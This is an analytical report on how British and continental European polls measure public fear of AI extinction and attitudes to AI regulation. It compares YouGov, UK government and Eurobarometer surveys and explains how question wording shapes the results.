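# British and Continental European Public Opinion on AI Catastrophe and Regulation

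## What is being compared, and how do pollsters ask about it?

Pollsters have asked people in Britain and continental Europe about artificial intelligence (AI) for about a decade. Most of their questions concern everyday matters such as jobs, trust and usefulness. A few concern extinction-level AI risk (the possibility that AI ends the human race) or AI catastrophe more broadly, which includes loss of human control and disasters that kill very many people. Those few drew political interest in 2023, when British ministers began to talk about such risks.

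In late 2023 the British government emphasised the risk of catastrophe from AI, while the European Union emphasised safe products and rights. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where the attending governments signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023 and which came into force in August 2024. Much like a product-safety law, the Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, and puts duties on the makers of others to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU also signed the Bletchley declaration, and the Act has some rules on "systemic risk" from the largest models.

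One explanation is that the British public was more afraid of extinction than continental publics were, and British leaders responded to that fear. The rival explanation is that the publics were about equally afraid and only elite framing differed, meaning how ministers, officials, experts and campaigners describe the problem with AI. When pollsters ask the same question about extinction in Britain and on the continent, Britons should report clearly more fear if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

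People can dislike AI, or want strict rules for it, without expecting it to kill everyone, so differences between Britain and the continent in those attitudes can't show whether they differ in fear of extinction. In an American poll from August 2025 by YouGov (2025), a British polling company, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, against 11% of those aged 65 and over. Yet the two groups were about equally negative about AI in general (40% and 38%). These are subgroups of a few hundred people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but fear of extinction, general negativity and demand for regulation need to be treated separately.

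### The surveys

Most of the evidence comes from six survey series. YouGov has asked British samples about human extinction since 2016; the 2022 round, for instance, covered 1,747 adults in Great Britain (YouGov, 2022). The British government has a tracker (a survey that repeats the same questions to show change over time) called Public Attitudes to Data and AI, or PADAI. The EU institutions commission the Eurobarometer surveys. The other three series use the same questions in many countries at about the same time: the polling company Ipsos's AI Monitor, YouGov's cross-national polls, and the Global Attitudes Survey from Pew Research Center, an American non-profit.

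| Survey | Countries | Sample | Years | Asks about extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov's British polls | Great Britain | Opt-in online panel | Since 2016 | Yes, with a list of threats |
| PADAI tracker (British government) | United Kingdom | Online panel, plus telephone interviews with people who are rarely online | Since 2021 | No regular question |
| Eurobarometer (EU institutions) | 27 member states, sometimes others | Face-to-face for the main series, online for many short ones | Since the 1970s | Not in its AI surveys |
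| Ipsos AI Monitor | 30 in 2025, including Britain | Online panel | Yearly since 2022 | No |
| YouGov's cross-national polls | 12 in 2025, including Britain | Opt-in online panel | August, September and December 2025 | Yes, in August only, in nine countries |
| Pew Global Attitudes Survey | 25, including Britain | Probability sample | Spring 2025 | No |

Of the three cross-national series, only YouGov's asks about extinction. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) drew on almost 25,000 interviews from YouGov's 2025 polls, but their extinction data come only from the August poll. That poll covered Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, as well as the United States, Canada and Australia.

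The Ipsos survey has a wider reach but asks about milder concerns. In 2025 it covered 23,216 adults, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It asks whether they agree with statements such as "AI products make me nervous" or "AI products have more benefits than drawbacks". The set of countries has changed over the years, so a shift in the worldwide average can partly reflect which countries were included. Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and in the median country 34% were more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025). It also asks whom people trust to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Both surveys are good evidence of the public mood, but neither distinguishes people who fear for their jobs from people who fear for humanity's survival.

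Eurobarometer would be the natural source on continental opinion, and interviewers for the Standard Eurobarometer, its general survey of political attitudes, still visit the United Kingdom. *Europeans see strong benefits from EU membership* reports UK interviews in autumn 2025, and Eurobarometer (2026) reports more in March and April 2026. But the headline results of those rounds cover only EU citizens (26,415 of them in 2026), and the United Kingdom is included as an addition, alongside nine candidate and potential candidate countries.

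Eurobarometer surveys on single subjects usually leave Britain out, and these surveys contain most of the AI questions. A 2025 Special Eurobarometer on food safety covered the 27 member states and seven candidate countries, according to EFSA's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025), and a Flash Eurobarometer (a short, quick survey) of June 2026 covered only the 27 member states, according to Eurobarometer (2026). The Special Eurobarometer on the "Digital Decade" was conducted in February and March 2026, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). Pollsters asked whether developers should face careful regulation or as few restrictions as possible. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) compares Belgium with an average of the member states, but there is no British figure to compare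 with that average.

When a poll covers only Britain, any comparison with continental Europe has to use a figure from a different survey. Suppose a British poll finds 40% of people worried about some danger and a Eurobarometer survey finds 30%. The ten-point gap could reflect a real difference between the countries. It could equally reflect differences in the wording, the month, the answer options, or whether people filled in a web form or spoke to an interviewer at home. With one poll for each side, we can't tell how much each of these contributed. A cross-national survey removes most of the differences in method because it asks everyone the same question, in the same format, at about the same time. Translation can still shift the meaning of a word like "concerned", and a pollster's panel may be better in one country than in another, but this is the only design here that allows a gap between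 Britain and France to be attributed mostly to real differences between the two countries.

The type of sample also matters, though probably less. YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in panel of volunteers and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Its American polls are weighted by gender, age, race, education, region and past vote, among other things. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, and the public cannot volunteer. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) explains that Pew draws home addresses at random for its American panel. Surveys with the Eurobarometer name do not necessarily use a probability sample. The archive record for the European Parliament's *Flash Eurobarometer 3592 (Social Media Survey 2025)* lists a web questionnaire and a non-probability quota sample.

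Volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways the weights don't cover. Online panellists might use AI more than average, for example, and in an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. If the first group's share of a panel were ten points too high and the second group's ten points too low, the overall figure would be 2.6 points too high, which is small compared with the difference that changing the question can make.

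### Open, list and direct questions

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed polling on AI, mostly from the United States and Britain, and concluded that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. Questions about extinction come in three main formats.

An open question gives respondents no list of answers to choose from. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. They then used a language model to sort the replies into categories and checked the results by hand. They counted "robots" as AI, but not "technology" on its own. This format picks up what is already on people's minds, so it comes closest of the three to measuring salience,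 the importance people give an issue compared with others. It misses anyone who finds AI extinction plausible but doesn't think of it unprompted. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may also think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

The longest series of polls using an open question comes from the United States. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, found that 7% of Americans named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure, from 2026. Each round had about 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Otto, who reported the December 2025 round for the group, called the method rough and put little weight on the exact percentage. The rise looks real, though its level is uncertain.

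In a pick-three list question, people choose up to three threats from a set that includes AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. The result shows how AI ranks, but strong worry about one threat can push another off the list. In the American poll of August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change and 12% chose AI, while 12% of Republicans chose climate change and 18% chose AI. Republicans may fear AI more, or they may have chosen it more often because fewer of them used a choice on climate change. The same could happen between countries, so that a public preoccupied with war or the climate looks calm about AI. The effect is probably limited, because many people choose fewer than three threats. The percentages in that poll add up to 208%, and 10% of people answered "don't know", so the rest chose about 2.3 threats on average, and at least a third of them must have chosen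 fewer than three.

A direct concern question names one danger and asks how worried the person is about it. Respondents don't have to choose between dangers, and the share who say they are worried is high for almost any danger. YouGov asks how concerned people are "about the possibility" that AI will bring the human race to an end. In 2023 some critics suspected that YouGov had primed respondents, because an earlier item in the same poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll in which that item came later, people could first say that AI extinction was impossible, and eight other threats appeared alongside AI. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in both polls.

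So the order of the questions made little difference, but naming a cause seems to have made more. In the second poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI. This is illogical, since extinction in general includes extinction by AI. In another survey, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without saying which, and 41% were concerned. The direct question seems to measure, in part, people's readiness to worry about whatever the pollster brings up.

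It is also unclear whether people who say they are "concerned about the possibility" of an event think it is likely or only that it would be terrible. In 2023, the share of Americans who called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely (44%) happened to nearly match the share concerned about it (46%), but 62% thought extinction from an act of God was likely and 42% were concerned about it.

Two US polls from summer 2025 show how much the question format affects the result. Between 27 and 30 June, YouGov (2025) put the direct question to 1,112 adult citizens, and 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race (16% very, 27% somewhat). Between 14 and 16 August, it showed the list to 1,128 adult citizens from the same opt-in panel, and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence". The lower figure reflects the change of format, since Americans did not lose most of their fear in seven weeks.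 The polls had separate samples, so they don't show whether the 16% who chose AI in August match the 16% who were "very concerned" in June.

Could one simply convert the figures, say by cutting every direct result by two thirds? The other threats suggest not. YouGov's direct questions of April 2023 and its list of August 2025 overlap on six items:

| Threat | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chose it from the list, August 2025 |
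|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons / nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| An asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The polls are more than two years apart and their wording differs slightly, so the comparison is loose, but the size of the drop from one question format to the other clearly depends on the threat. The figure for nuclear war falls by a sixth, the figure for AI by about two thirds, and the figure for aliens almost to zero. There is no reason to expect the drop to be the same in every country either.

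Results also vary with the date of the poll, even when the question format is the same. The American figure on the direct question was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June and 45% in the poll that YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April 2026. A British poll from one spring and a French poll from the next could therefore differ by several points because of timing alone.

A difference in question format can easily look like a difference in opinion between countries. Elsey and Moss cite an open question on which 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, and a YouGov list from which about 17% of Britons chose it in 2023. These figures make the British look more fearful than the Dutch. But when Elsey and Moss asked Britons an open question, 9% named AI, a smaller share than among the Dutch.

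## How many Britons have feared that AI could end humanity?

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, very few Britons saw AI as a threat to human survival, even when a survey listed it as an option. YouGov first asked people to pick three likely causes of human extinction from a list in 2016, and 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". When YouGov (2022) repeated the question between 21 and 23 January 2022, 7% chose it, the same share as chose a solar flare. By mid-2023 the figure had risen to 17%, according to YouGov (2023).

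The January 2022 sample has a margin of error of just over one point for a figure as low as 7%. If the 2016 sample was about as large, the rise from 5% to 7% could be mostly sampling error, but the rise from 7% to 17% is far too big for that.

Even at 17%, AI was a long way down the list. It tied with the bees dying out and came just behind a meteor or asteroid (20%), while 55% chose nuclear war. The table compares AI with the three most popular choices and includes another question from the same surveys, which asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. Most of the 2016 figures were calculated from the changes that YouGov reported in 2022.

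| Threat | Likely cause of extinction: 2016 | January 2022 | Mid-2023 | Government should have a plan: 2016 | January 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% | 76% | 79% | 88% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| Robots / AI | 5% | 7% | 17% | 27% | 43% | 64% |

Measured from January 2022, fear of nuclear war rose by 12 points, slightly more than fear of AI, although YouGov's 2023 article called AI the only threat to have gained ground in the previous 15 months. YouGov may have been comparing with a further round from just after Russia invaded Ukraine in late February 2022, when fear of nuclear war had already risen. The article also gives 7% as the AI figure for February 2022, so AI's rise is the same size from either starting point.

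Both jumps followed dramatic news, which suggests that people's choices partly reflect recent headlines. But Covid was the biggest news story in decades, and the share choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, perhaps because people had just seen humanity survive one. Since heavy news coverage doesn't always move the figures much, at least some of the people who chose AI in 2023 had probably changed their minds about what it could do.

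It's harder to tell what changed their minds. The series has no reading between early 2022 and mid-2023, when ChatGPT arrived and experts issued a run of warnings. The 2023 round also came out a week after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded to a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for protection against extinction from AI to get as much priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the 17% may therefore have been only briefly alarmed. A later reading would help to settle this, and YouGov put a list to Britons again in August 2025 as part of its nine-country poll.

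### Contingency plans

Support for contingency plans against AI rose by more than the share choosing AI from the list as a cause of extinction. It went from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, the biggest change for any threat over that period, and then to 64% in mid-2023. The rise to 43% came before ministers began to talk about such risks, and while the share choosing AI as a cause of extinction hardly changed.

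The figures for pandemics changed similarly between 2016 and 2022. Support for a plan rose by 11 points, while the share who thought a pandemic might end humanity rose by 3 points. People can evidently want the government to be ready for something without expecting it to kill everyone. In the clearest case, 72% of Britons in January 2022 wanted a contingency plan for bees dying out, but only 16% chose this as a likely cause of human extinction.

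Respondents were selective about which plans they supported, even though approving of one more had no downside for them. Only 15% wanted a plan for an alien invasion, and in January 2022 a third of Britons said the government should not be developing one for AI, with another 24% unsure. Between January 2022 and mid-2023, support rose by 21 points for an AI plan, compared with nine for nuclear war, five for asteroids and one for climate change.

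By mid-2023, AI (64%) had drawn level with asteroids (62%) and with volcanoes and tsunamis (64%), though it was still at least 18 points behind the top three threats. This is good evidence that most Britons had come to see AI as a danger the government should prepare for, but only weak evidence that most of them feared extinction. It also doesn't show which rules they wanted, because the question didn't specify what a plan against AI would involve.

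### How likely, and how soon?

When people pick three causes from a list, their answers show only how they rank the causes. Someone who expects humanity to last another million years can still choose AI because they think it would probably be the cause if humanity ever died out. So the rise to 17% doesn't show that more people expected a catastrophe.

In January 2022, YouGov found that 9% of Britons thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime, including 2% who thought it "very likely". Another 79% called it unlikely, and most of them said "very unlikely". Among people aged 18 to 24, 13% thought extinction likely, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. One would expect this difference because the question was about the respondent's own lifetime.

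Most people thought humanity would end in the very distant future or never. Only 3% thought humans would die out within 100 years, and another 12% within 500. About a quarter (24%) thought it would take more than 1,000 years, 23% thought it would never happen, and 27% didn't know. The public had become a little more pessimistic since 2016, when 30% said "never" and 10% expected extinction within 500 years. But this change came before AI rose on the list of likely causes, and over the same period climate change gained 11 points as a likely cause while AI gained two.

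In mid-2023, YouGov found that the share of Britons who thought extinction likely in their lifetime had barely changed, at 9–11% across the two years, although AI had gained ten points as a possible cause. Britons seem to have changed their ranking of the dangers without changing their estimate of the overall risk.

If no more than 11% of Britons thought that anything was likely to wipe out humanity in their lifetime, then at most about 11% could consistently have thought that AI was likely to. The real share was probably much lower, since most of those people presumably had nuclear war or climate change in mind. If they chose AI from the list at the same rate as everyone else, about 2% of adults would have both expected extinction and blamed AI. They may well have chosen AI more often, so 2% is only an order-of-magnitude guess.

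The 11% ceiling depends on people answering consistently, which Americans didn't always do in 2023 polls. If YouGov had asked Britons in the same month how likely AI in particular was to end the human race, more than 11% might have answered "likely" simply because the question named a cause.

### What AI brings to mind

In May 2023 YouGov asked Britons what they thought of first when AI came up. For 17% it was the risk to humanity's survival, and for 52% it was everyday effects, such as what AI might do to jobs and society. When YouGov asked again in the week of the Bletchley summit, the figures were 18% and 50%.

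Half a year of warnings, ending with a widely reported summit, made no measurable difference to people's associations with AI. YouGov noted that answers to the survey's other questions had also stayed constant. This makes it less likely that fear of extinction kept rising through 2023, though the list question might have shown a change that this one did not.

The 17% who thought of survival first and the 17% who chose AI from the list were not necessarily the same people. Someone can choose AI from a list of ways the world could end and still think first of their job when they hear about AI at work. Even so, about one in six seems like a large share of people to associate a technology first with the end of humanity, since many of them could already have used it for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

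Many of these opinions were probably loosely held. In the same November survey, only 7% of Britons claimed a great deal of understanding of what AI is, and around half said they had little or no understanding of it or of the issues around it. People who have thought little about a subject tend to take their answers from whatever the question suggests. Between 55% and 63% of people aged 18 to 24 claimed at least a fair amount of understanding, compared with roughly 35% of those aged 65 and over.

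A month after the summit, YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how an AI superintelligence, defined as one more intellectually capable than the smartest humans, would treat people. It found that 42% expected poor treatment and 15% expected good treatment. YouGov suggested that decades of *Terminator* and *Matrix* films might have contributed to the pessimism. The question is closer to loss of human control than to extinction. It also asks people to assume that the superintelligence already exists, so someone who thinks such a machine is impossible could give the pessimistic answer without being worried about it.

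### Without a list

All of these questions mentioned AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Elsey and Moss asked an open question for the think tank Rethink Priorities that did not mention AI and gave respondents three blanks to fill in. Only 9% of Britons named AI. The table compares the most relevant answers with YouGov's list from the year before.

| Threat | Chose it from YouGov's list, mid-2023 | Wrote it down unprompted, summer 2024 |
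|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (2024: also other weapons of mass destruction) | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| A pandemic | 29% | 37% |
| An asteroid (2024: also other cosmic events) | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

A larger share of people named each of climate change, pandemics and asteroids on the open question than chose it from YouGov's list. One reason is that nearly everyone filled in all three blanks on the open question, whereas people using the list tended to choose about two threats. In January 2022, for example, Britons who gave an answer chose about 2.4 each. One would expect the extra answers to raise the share naming every threat.

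Two threats, nuclear war and AI, scored lower. The drop for nuclear war is probably due to how the answers were sorted, because many people simply wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. When they combined war of every kind with weapons of mass destruction, the figure was 75%. Sorting doesn't explain the drop for AI, unless many of the people who wrote only "technology" were thinking of AI.

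Some people may have left AI out for fear of looking silly, while others never thought of it. The more people left it out from embarrassment, the more fear the survey would have missed, but the results don't show how many had each reason. Because people answered online, without an interviewer, embarrassment probably explains less of the gap than not thinking of AI does.

The result is also consistent with the "first thought" question, although the percentages differ. About 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when asked about AI, while 9% put AI among their top three causes when asked about human extinction. A minority connect the two ideas, and the connection comes more easily to people who are already thinking about AI.

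In 2024, voters for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, were the most likely to name AI. This surprised the researchers, since Reform had not raised the issue in its manifesto. They suggested that Reform voters, who mentioned climate change much less often, may have had a blank left over for another answer. YouGov's 2022 tables show a similar pattern. AI was chosen by 10% of Conservative voters and 6% of Labour voters, while climate change was chosen by 30% of Conservatives and 61% of Labour voters.

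However, the idea that people picked AI to fill a spare choice explains the results from YouGov's list less well. People didn't have to use all their choices, and Conservatives who gave an answer chose about 2.3 threats each, slightly fewer than Labour voters (2.4). Both groups had choices left over that they didn't use on AI. So the right may really have been a little more inclined than the left to see AI as a danger.

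Like YouGov's list, the open question doesn't measure how likely people think the danger is. Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. If British opinion is similarly spread out, the 9% who wrote "AI" will include people who see it as a remote possibility and people who are seriously frightened.

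The figure is probably also out of date. Since 2024, Americans have become more likely to name AI on the same kind of question, and there is no obvious reason for British awareness to have stayed the same.

### From late 2025 to the warnings of September 2026

In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That is far higher than 17% or 9%. Some of the difference may be real growth in fear, but most of it probably comes from the question. YouGov asked directly about concern and used mild wording. People could be concerned that AI "could pose a threat" without thinking the threat was likely, and a threat to humanity need not be a threat of extinction. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment or help dictators could honestly say they were concerned.

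In the same survey, only 37% of UK adults said they never used AI, and 34% said they used it frequently. Since 75% were concerned about the threat AI posed, over a third of adults must have been both concerned about it and using it. That isn't irrational, since one person's refusal to use a chatbot would do nothing to protect humanity. But it suggests that many people agree with the concern when a pollster raises it and then set it aside.

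The fear that AI could cause human extinction returned to the news in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days a former colleague, a senior safety researcher, publicly put the chance of AI killing every human within ten years at more than one in ten. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post went viral, and by the 11th Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) had carried an AFP story on whether governments were moving fast enough.

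That same week, on 10 September, YouGov asked the British public about extinction in one of its daily questions. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people whether the prospect of AI ending all human life was "realistic" or "unrealistic". The question measures whether people find the idea plausible, not whether they pick it from a list or how concerned they are about it. "Realistic" is also a much weaker word than "likely", and a person who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably choose it.

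Questions of this kind can produce large figures. In October 2025, when YouGov asked 1,770 Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53% said somewhat or very likely, and calling the risk "realistic" is a weaker claim than that. Even if most Britons called it realistic, only a minority might rank AI among the top three causes of extinction, so the result couldn't be used as the next point in the series that runs from 5% to 17%.

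Some of the causes that pollsters treat as separate also overlap. In the AFP story, a computer science professor warned that AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems". A Briton who feared this might call extinction by AI realistic, yet choose nuclear war rather than AI from a list. The list could therefore understate fear of AI among people who have thought about how a catastrophe might happen.

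YouGov titled its article on the week's polling *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* and linked the survey to "a series of warnings" from that week. The rise in worry is plausible and fits the direction of the earlier polls. But "the impact of AI" covers jobs and much else, so growing worry about it is only indirect evidence of growing fear of extinction. The list question remains the best British evidence that this fear has grown, and most of the increase it recorded happened between early 2022 and mid-2023.

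A poll taken during a burst of warnings is also likely to catch worry near its peak. YouGov will need to repeat the same questions in a quieter month to show whether September 2026 changed British opinion for longer than a few weeks. Looking at the public's concerns again in October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that privacy and trust stood out and that half of Britons were using AI every week.

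## What do official surveys in Britain and the EU ask about AI?

The published results of official surveys in Britain and the EU contain no question about extinction from AI. The closest thing is an answer option about humans losing control of AI, which British officials have offered respondents at least twice but the published EU results don't mention. If these surveys asked about extinction, they would be the best evidence for comparing British and continental fears of AI, because they are much larger than YouGov's polls on extinction and some of them select respondents at random.

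### The PADAI tracker

The British government launched the Public Attitudes to Data and AI (PADAI) tracker in late 2021, mainly to follow attitudes to the use of data. In each wave, the research company Savanta interviews more than 4,000 adults online and about 200 people with very few digital skills by telephone. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, ran the first three waves and reported them in *Public attitudes to data and AI*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) added the fourth in its 2024 report of the same name.

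| Wave | Interviews | Online sample | Telephone sample | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2021 to January 2022 | 4,250 | 200 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | June and July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 | 20% | Not reported |
| 3 | August and September 2023 | 4,225 | 209 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | July and August 2024 | 4,947 | 200 | 33% | 43% |

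The apparent tripling in the share of optimists between 2023 and 2024 is probably mostly due to a change in how analysts grouped the answers. Respondents gave a score from 0 to 10 in both years. In 2023 the analysts counted 0 to 3 as negative and 8 to 10 as positive, which left 58% in a neutral band of 4 to 7. In 2024 only about 20% counted as neutral, so the analysts had apparently narrowed the band, perhaps to the middle score alone. The rise in pessimism from 20% to 25% between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy, because the analysts made that comparison themselves using the same bands.

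These percentages come from the online samples, which may slightly overstate the public's optimism about AI. In 2024, 51% of the telephone group expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 29% of the online sample. Only 77 people in the telephone group answered, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but one would expect people who struggle with computers to be more pessimistic.

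Savanta also asked people for one word that best described how they felt about AI. "Scary" came first every time, with 9% of valid replies in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. Over the same period, the number of people who wrote "robot" fell from 228 to 103. DSIT suggested that the public might be moving from sensational ideas about AI to more realistic ones. That may be right, but fear evidently didn't fade. The word "scary" also doesn't show whether someone fears for their job or for the human race.

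In August 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit, respondents to the tracker chose up to three answers from a list of the greatest risks that AI posed to society. The most common choice was the loss of jobs (45%), followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills (35%) and "humans losing control over AI" (34%). Far fewer people chose biased AI leading to unfair outcomes (14%).

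When given the option, a third of the British public put loss of control among the top risks of AI. This is the strongest sign in any official survey that people were thinking about AI catastrophe. It's still a loose measure, because some may have imagined machines taking over the world, while others may have been thinking of a company that can't correct its own faulty software. Like YouGov's list, the question also only ranks the risks against each other.

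The figure is twice the 17% of Britons who, that same summer, chose AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction. But YouGov's list also included nuclear war and climate change, while the official survey listed loss of control only alongside other problems caused by AI. The share of the population that fears extinction could be almost anything below a third and still be compatible with both results.

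The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described loss of control as an "existential" risk, and thought that publicity in the preceding months probably explained why so many people recognised such risks. It also put the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism (23%) in this category. Most cybercrime doesn't threaten humanity, so treating both answers as evidence of existential fear would overstate that fear considerably. None of the answers in the published results mentions extinction or a threat to humanity.

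DSIT asked the question again in 2024 and added two possible answers, one about AI collecting personal data without consent and one about its energy use. The results would have shown whether fear of losing control grew or shrank after the summit, but the chapters on AI don't include them. Those chapters mostly cover questions about specific areas of life, in which 44% expected AI to make online news less trustworthy and 40% expected it to harm job opportunities for people like themselves.

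The idea that AI threatens humanity does come up in the 2024 report, in an analysis of posts on the social network X. Researchers read 3,539 posts by news organisations and about 3,000 by users in general. They found that news accounts often covered risks in a "sensational style", relying heavily on one well-known technology figure's warnings about humanity. Posts by users in general dealt more with surveillance, misinformation and cyber-attacks. News coverage can therefore differ from what people themselves discuss, though people who post on X are not representative of the country.

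### Two newer British surveys

DSIT's newer Public Engagement Survey has a much better sample. For the first round, between November 2025 and March 2026, DSIT (2026) picked addresses at random and obtained usable answers from 30,698 people aged 16 or over. About one in five adults at those addresses took part, which is a respectable rate for this kind of survey, though people interested in technology may have been more likely to reply.

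DSIT's questionnaire lists 13 possible concerns about the use of AI, and people could tick as many as they liked. The last is "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled". This wording is closer to the catastrophe that experts warn about than the tracker's answer, because "evolving" suggests AI developing beyond its makers' control more than a mere fault.

The most common concern was that information from AI might be inaccurate (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%), false or misleading information (64%) and job losses (63%). DSIT's written summary lists six common concerns, the lowest at 57%, and gives no figure for uncontrollable AI. These seem to be the top six, so fewer than 57% probably ticked uncontrollable AI.

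Only 3% of people had no concerns at all. When people rated AI's overall effect on society from 1 to 10, 58% chose a score between 4 and 7, 8% chose the lowest score and 2% chose the highest. People who select many concerns from a list are therefore not necessarily hostile to AI or terrified of it.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a simpler question about whether AI has more risks or benefits. ONS (2026) found that in June 2026, 38% of adults in Great Britain saw more risks than benefits, 13% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. This sample is also good, because the 3,510 respondents were randomly selected from people who had taken part in earlier official surveys.

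The share who saw more risks was 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, then rose by 13 points in less than two years. A fall in "don't know" answers, from 10% to 5%, could account for at most about five of those points, so the rest must reflect a real shift in opinion. The rise came well after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The ONS first asked the question that month, so there is no earlier figure to show whether publicity before the summit had already had an effect.

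Before they answer, respondents read a definition of AI whose examples include virtual assistants, music and TV recommendations, chatbots and face recognition for unlocking phones. Those examples are unlikely to bring human extinction to mind, so the 38% can't be treated as people who fear catastrophe. When the ONS asked how AI could harm people's own lives, the most common answers were difficulty in telling whether news is fake (81%), the use of personal data without consent (77%) and a higher chance of cybercrime (63%). About half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk.

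### The Eurobarometer surveys

The most detailed recent EU figures come from the 2026 Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of technology targets for 2030. The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports what keeps people from using AI. The most common reasons were concerns about privacy or data protection (39%), inaccurate information (36%) and ethical issues or misuse (32%). About 20% mentioned the environment, according to The Brussels Times, and other reasons included jobs, bias and seeing no need for AI.

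Asking people about obstacles to using AI is a poor way to learn what they fear from it. Someone who believes that AI could wipe out humanity may still ask a chatbot for recipes, and someone with no fears may not need AI. So the survey would probably miss much of the concern about catastrophe even if its list of answers included a suitable one.

The survey also found that 87% of EU citizens agreed that online manipulation threatened democracy. The question covered disinformation and foreign interference as well as deepfakes and other content made with AI, so someone worried only about Russian trolls writing posts by hand could agree. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people think about AI, though the Brussels Times reported it as a belief that AI threatens democracy.

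In the European Parliament's autumn 2025 survey, about seven in ten people across the EU were highly worried about disinformation and about fake content made with AI. The Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global challenges in new EU survey* gives somewhat higher figures for Ireland, 76% for disinformation and 75% for fake AI content. Almost as many people in Ireland worried that their data were poorly protected (74%) or that a handful of large firms controlled social media (73%). Because all four figures are within three points of each other, they probably reflect a general unease about the internet more than a specific view of AI.

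Two other EU surveys each deal with AI in one area of life, and neither covers human survival. A Eurobarometer on AI and robots at work found "a degree of caution", mainly about employment, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. A short Eurobarometer of nearly 25,800 people in May 2025 dealt with education. Agence Europe's *Despite fears related to inequalities and AI use* (2025) reports that 63% of respondents thought mastering AI would be essential by 2030 and 54% thought AI could bring both benefits and risks.

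### Which risks do the lists contain?

The table compares the answers that four surveys offered and, where the published text gives it, the share of people who chose each one. A dash means the published results don't mention the answer. For DSIT's survey, the questionnaire shows which answers weren't offered.

| Risk | PADAI, 2023 | DSIT, 2025/26 | ONS, June 2026 | Digital Decade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
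| What people chose | Up to three of the greatest risks to society | Any concerns about the use of AI | Any harms to their own life | Obstacles to using AI |
| Human extinction | – | Not offered | – | – |
| Loss of human control | 34% | Offered | – | – |
| Loss of jobs | 45% | 63% | About half of under-50s | Offered |
| Loss of creativity or thinking skills | 35% | 57% | – | – |
| Cybercrime | 23%, with terrorism | Not offered separately | 63% | – |
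| Misuse of personal data | Added in 2024 | 69%, with security | 77% | 39% |
| Inaccurate information | – | 74% | – | 36% |
| Fake news or images | – | 62% to 64% | 81% | – |
| Bias | 14% | Offered | – | Offered |
| Harm to the environment | Added in 2024 | Offered | – | 20% |

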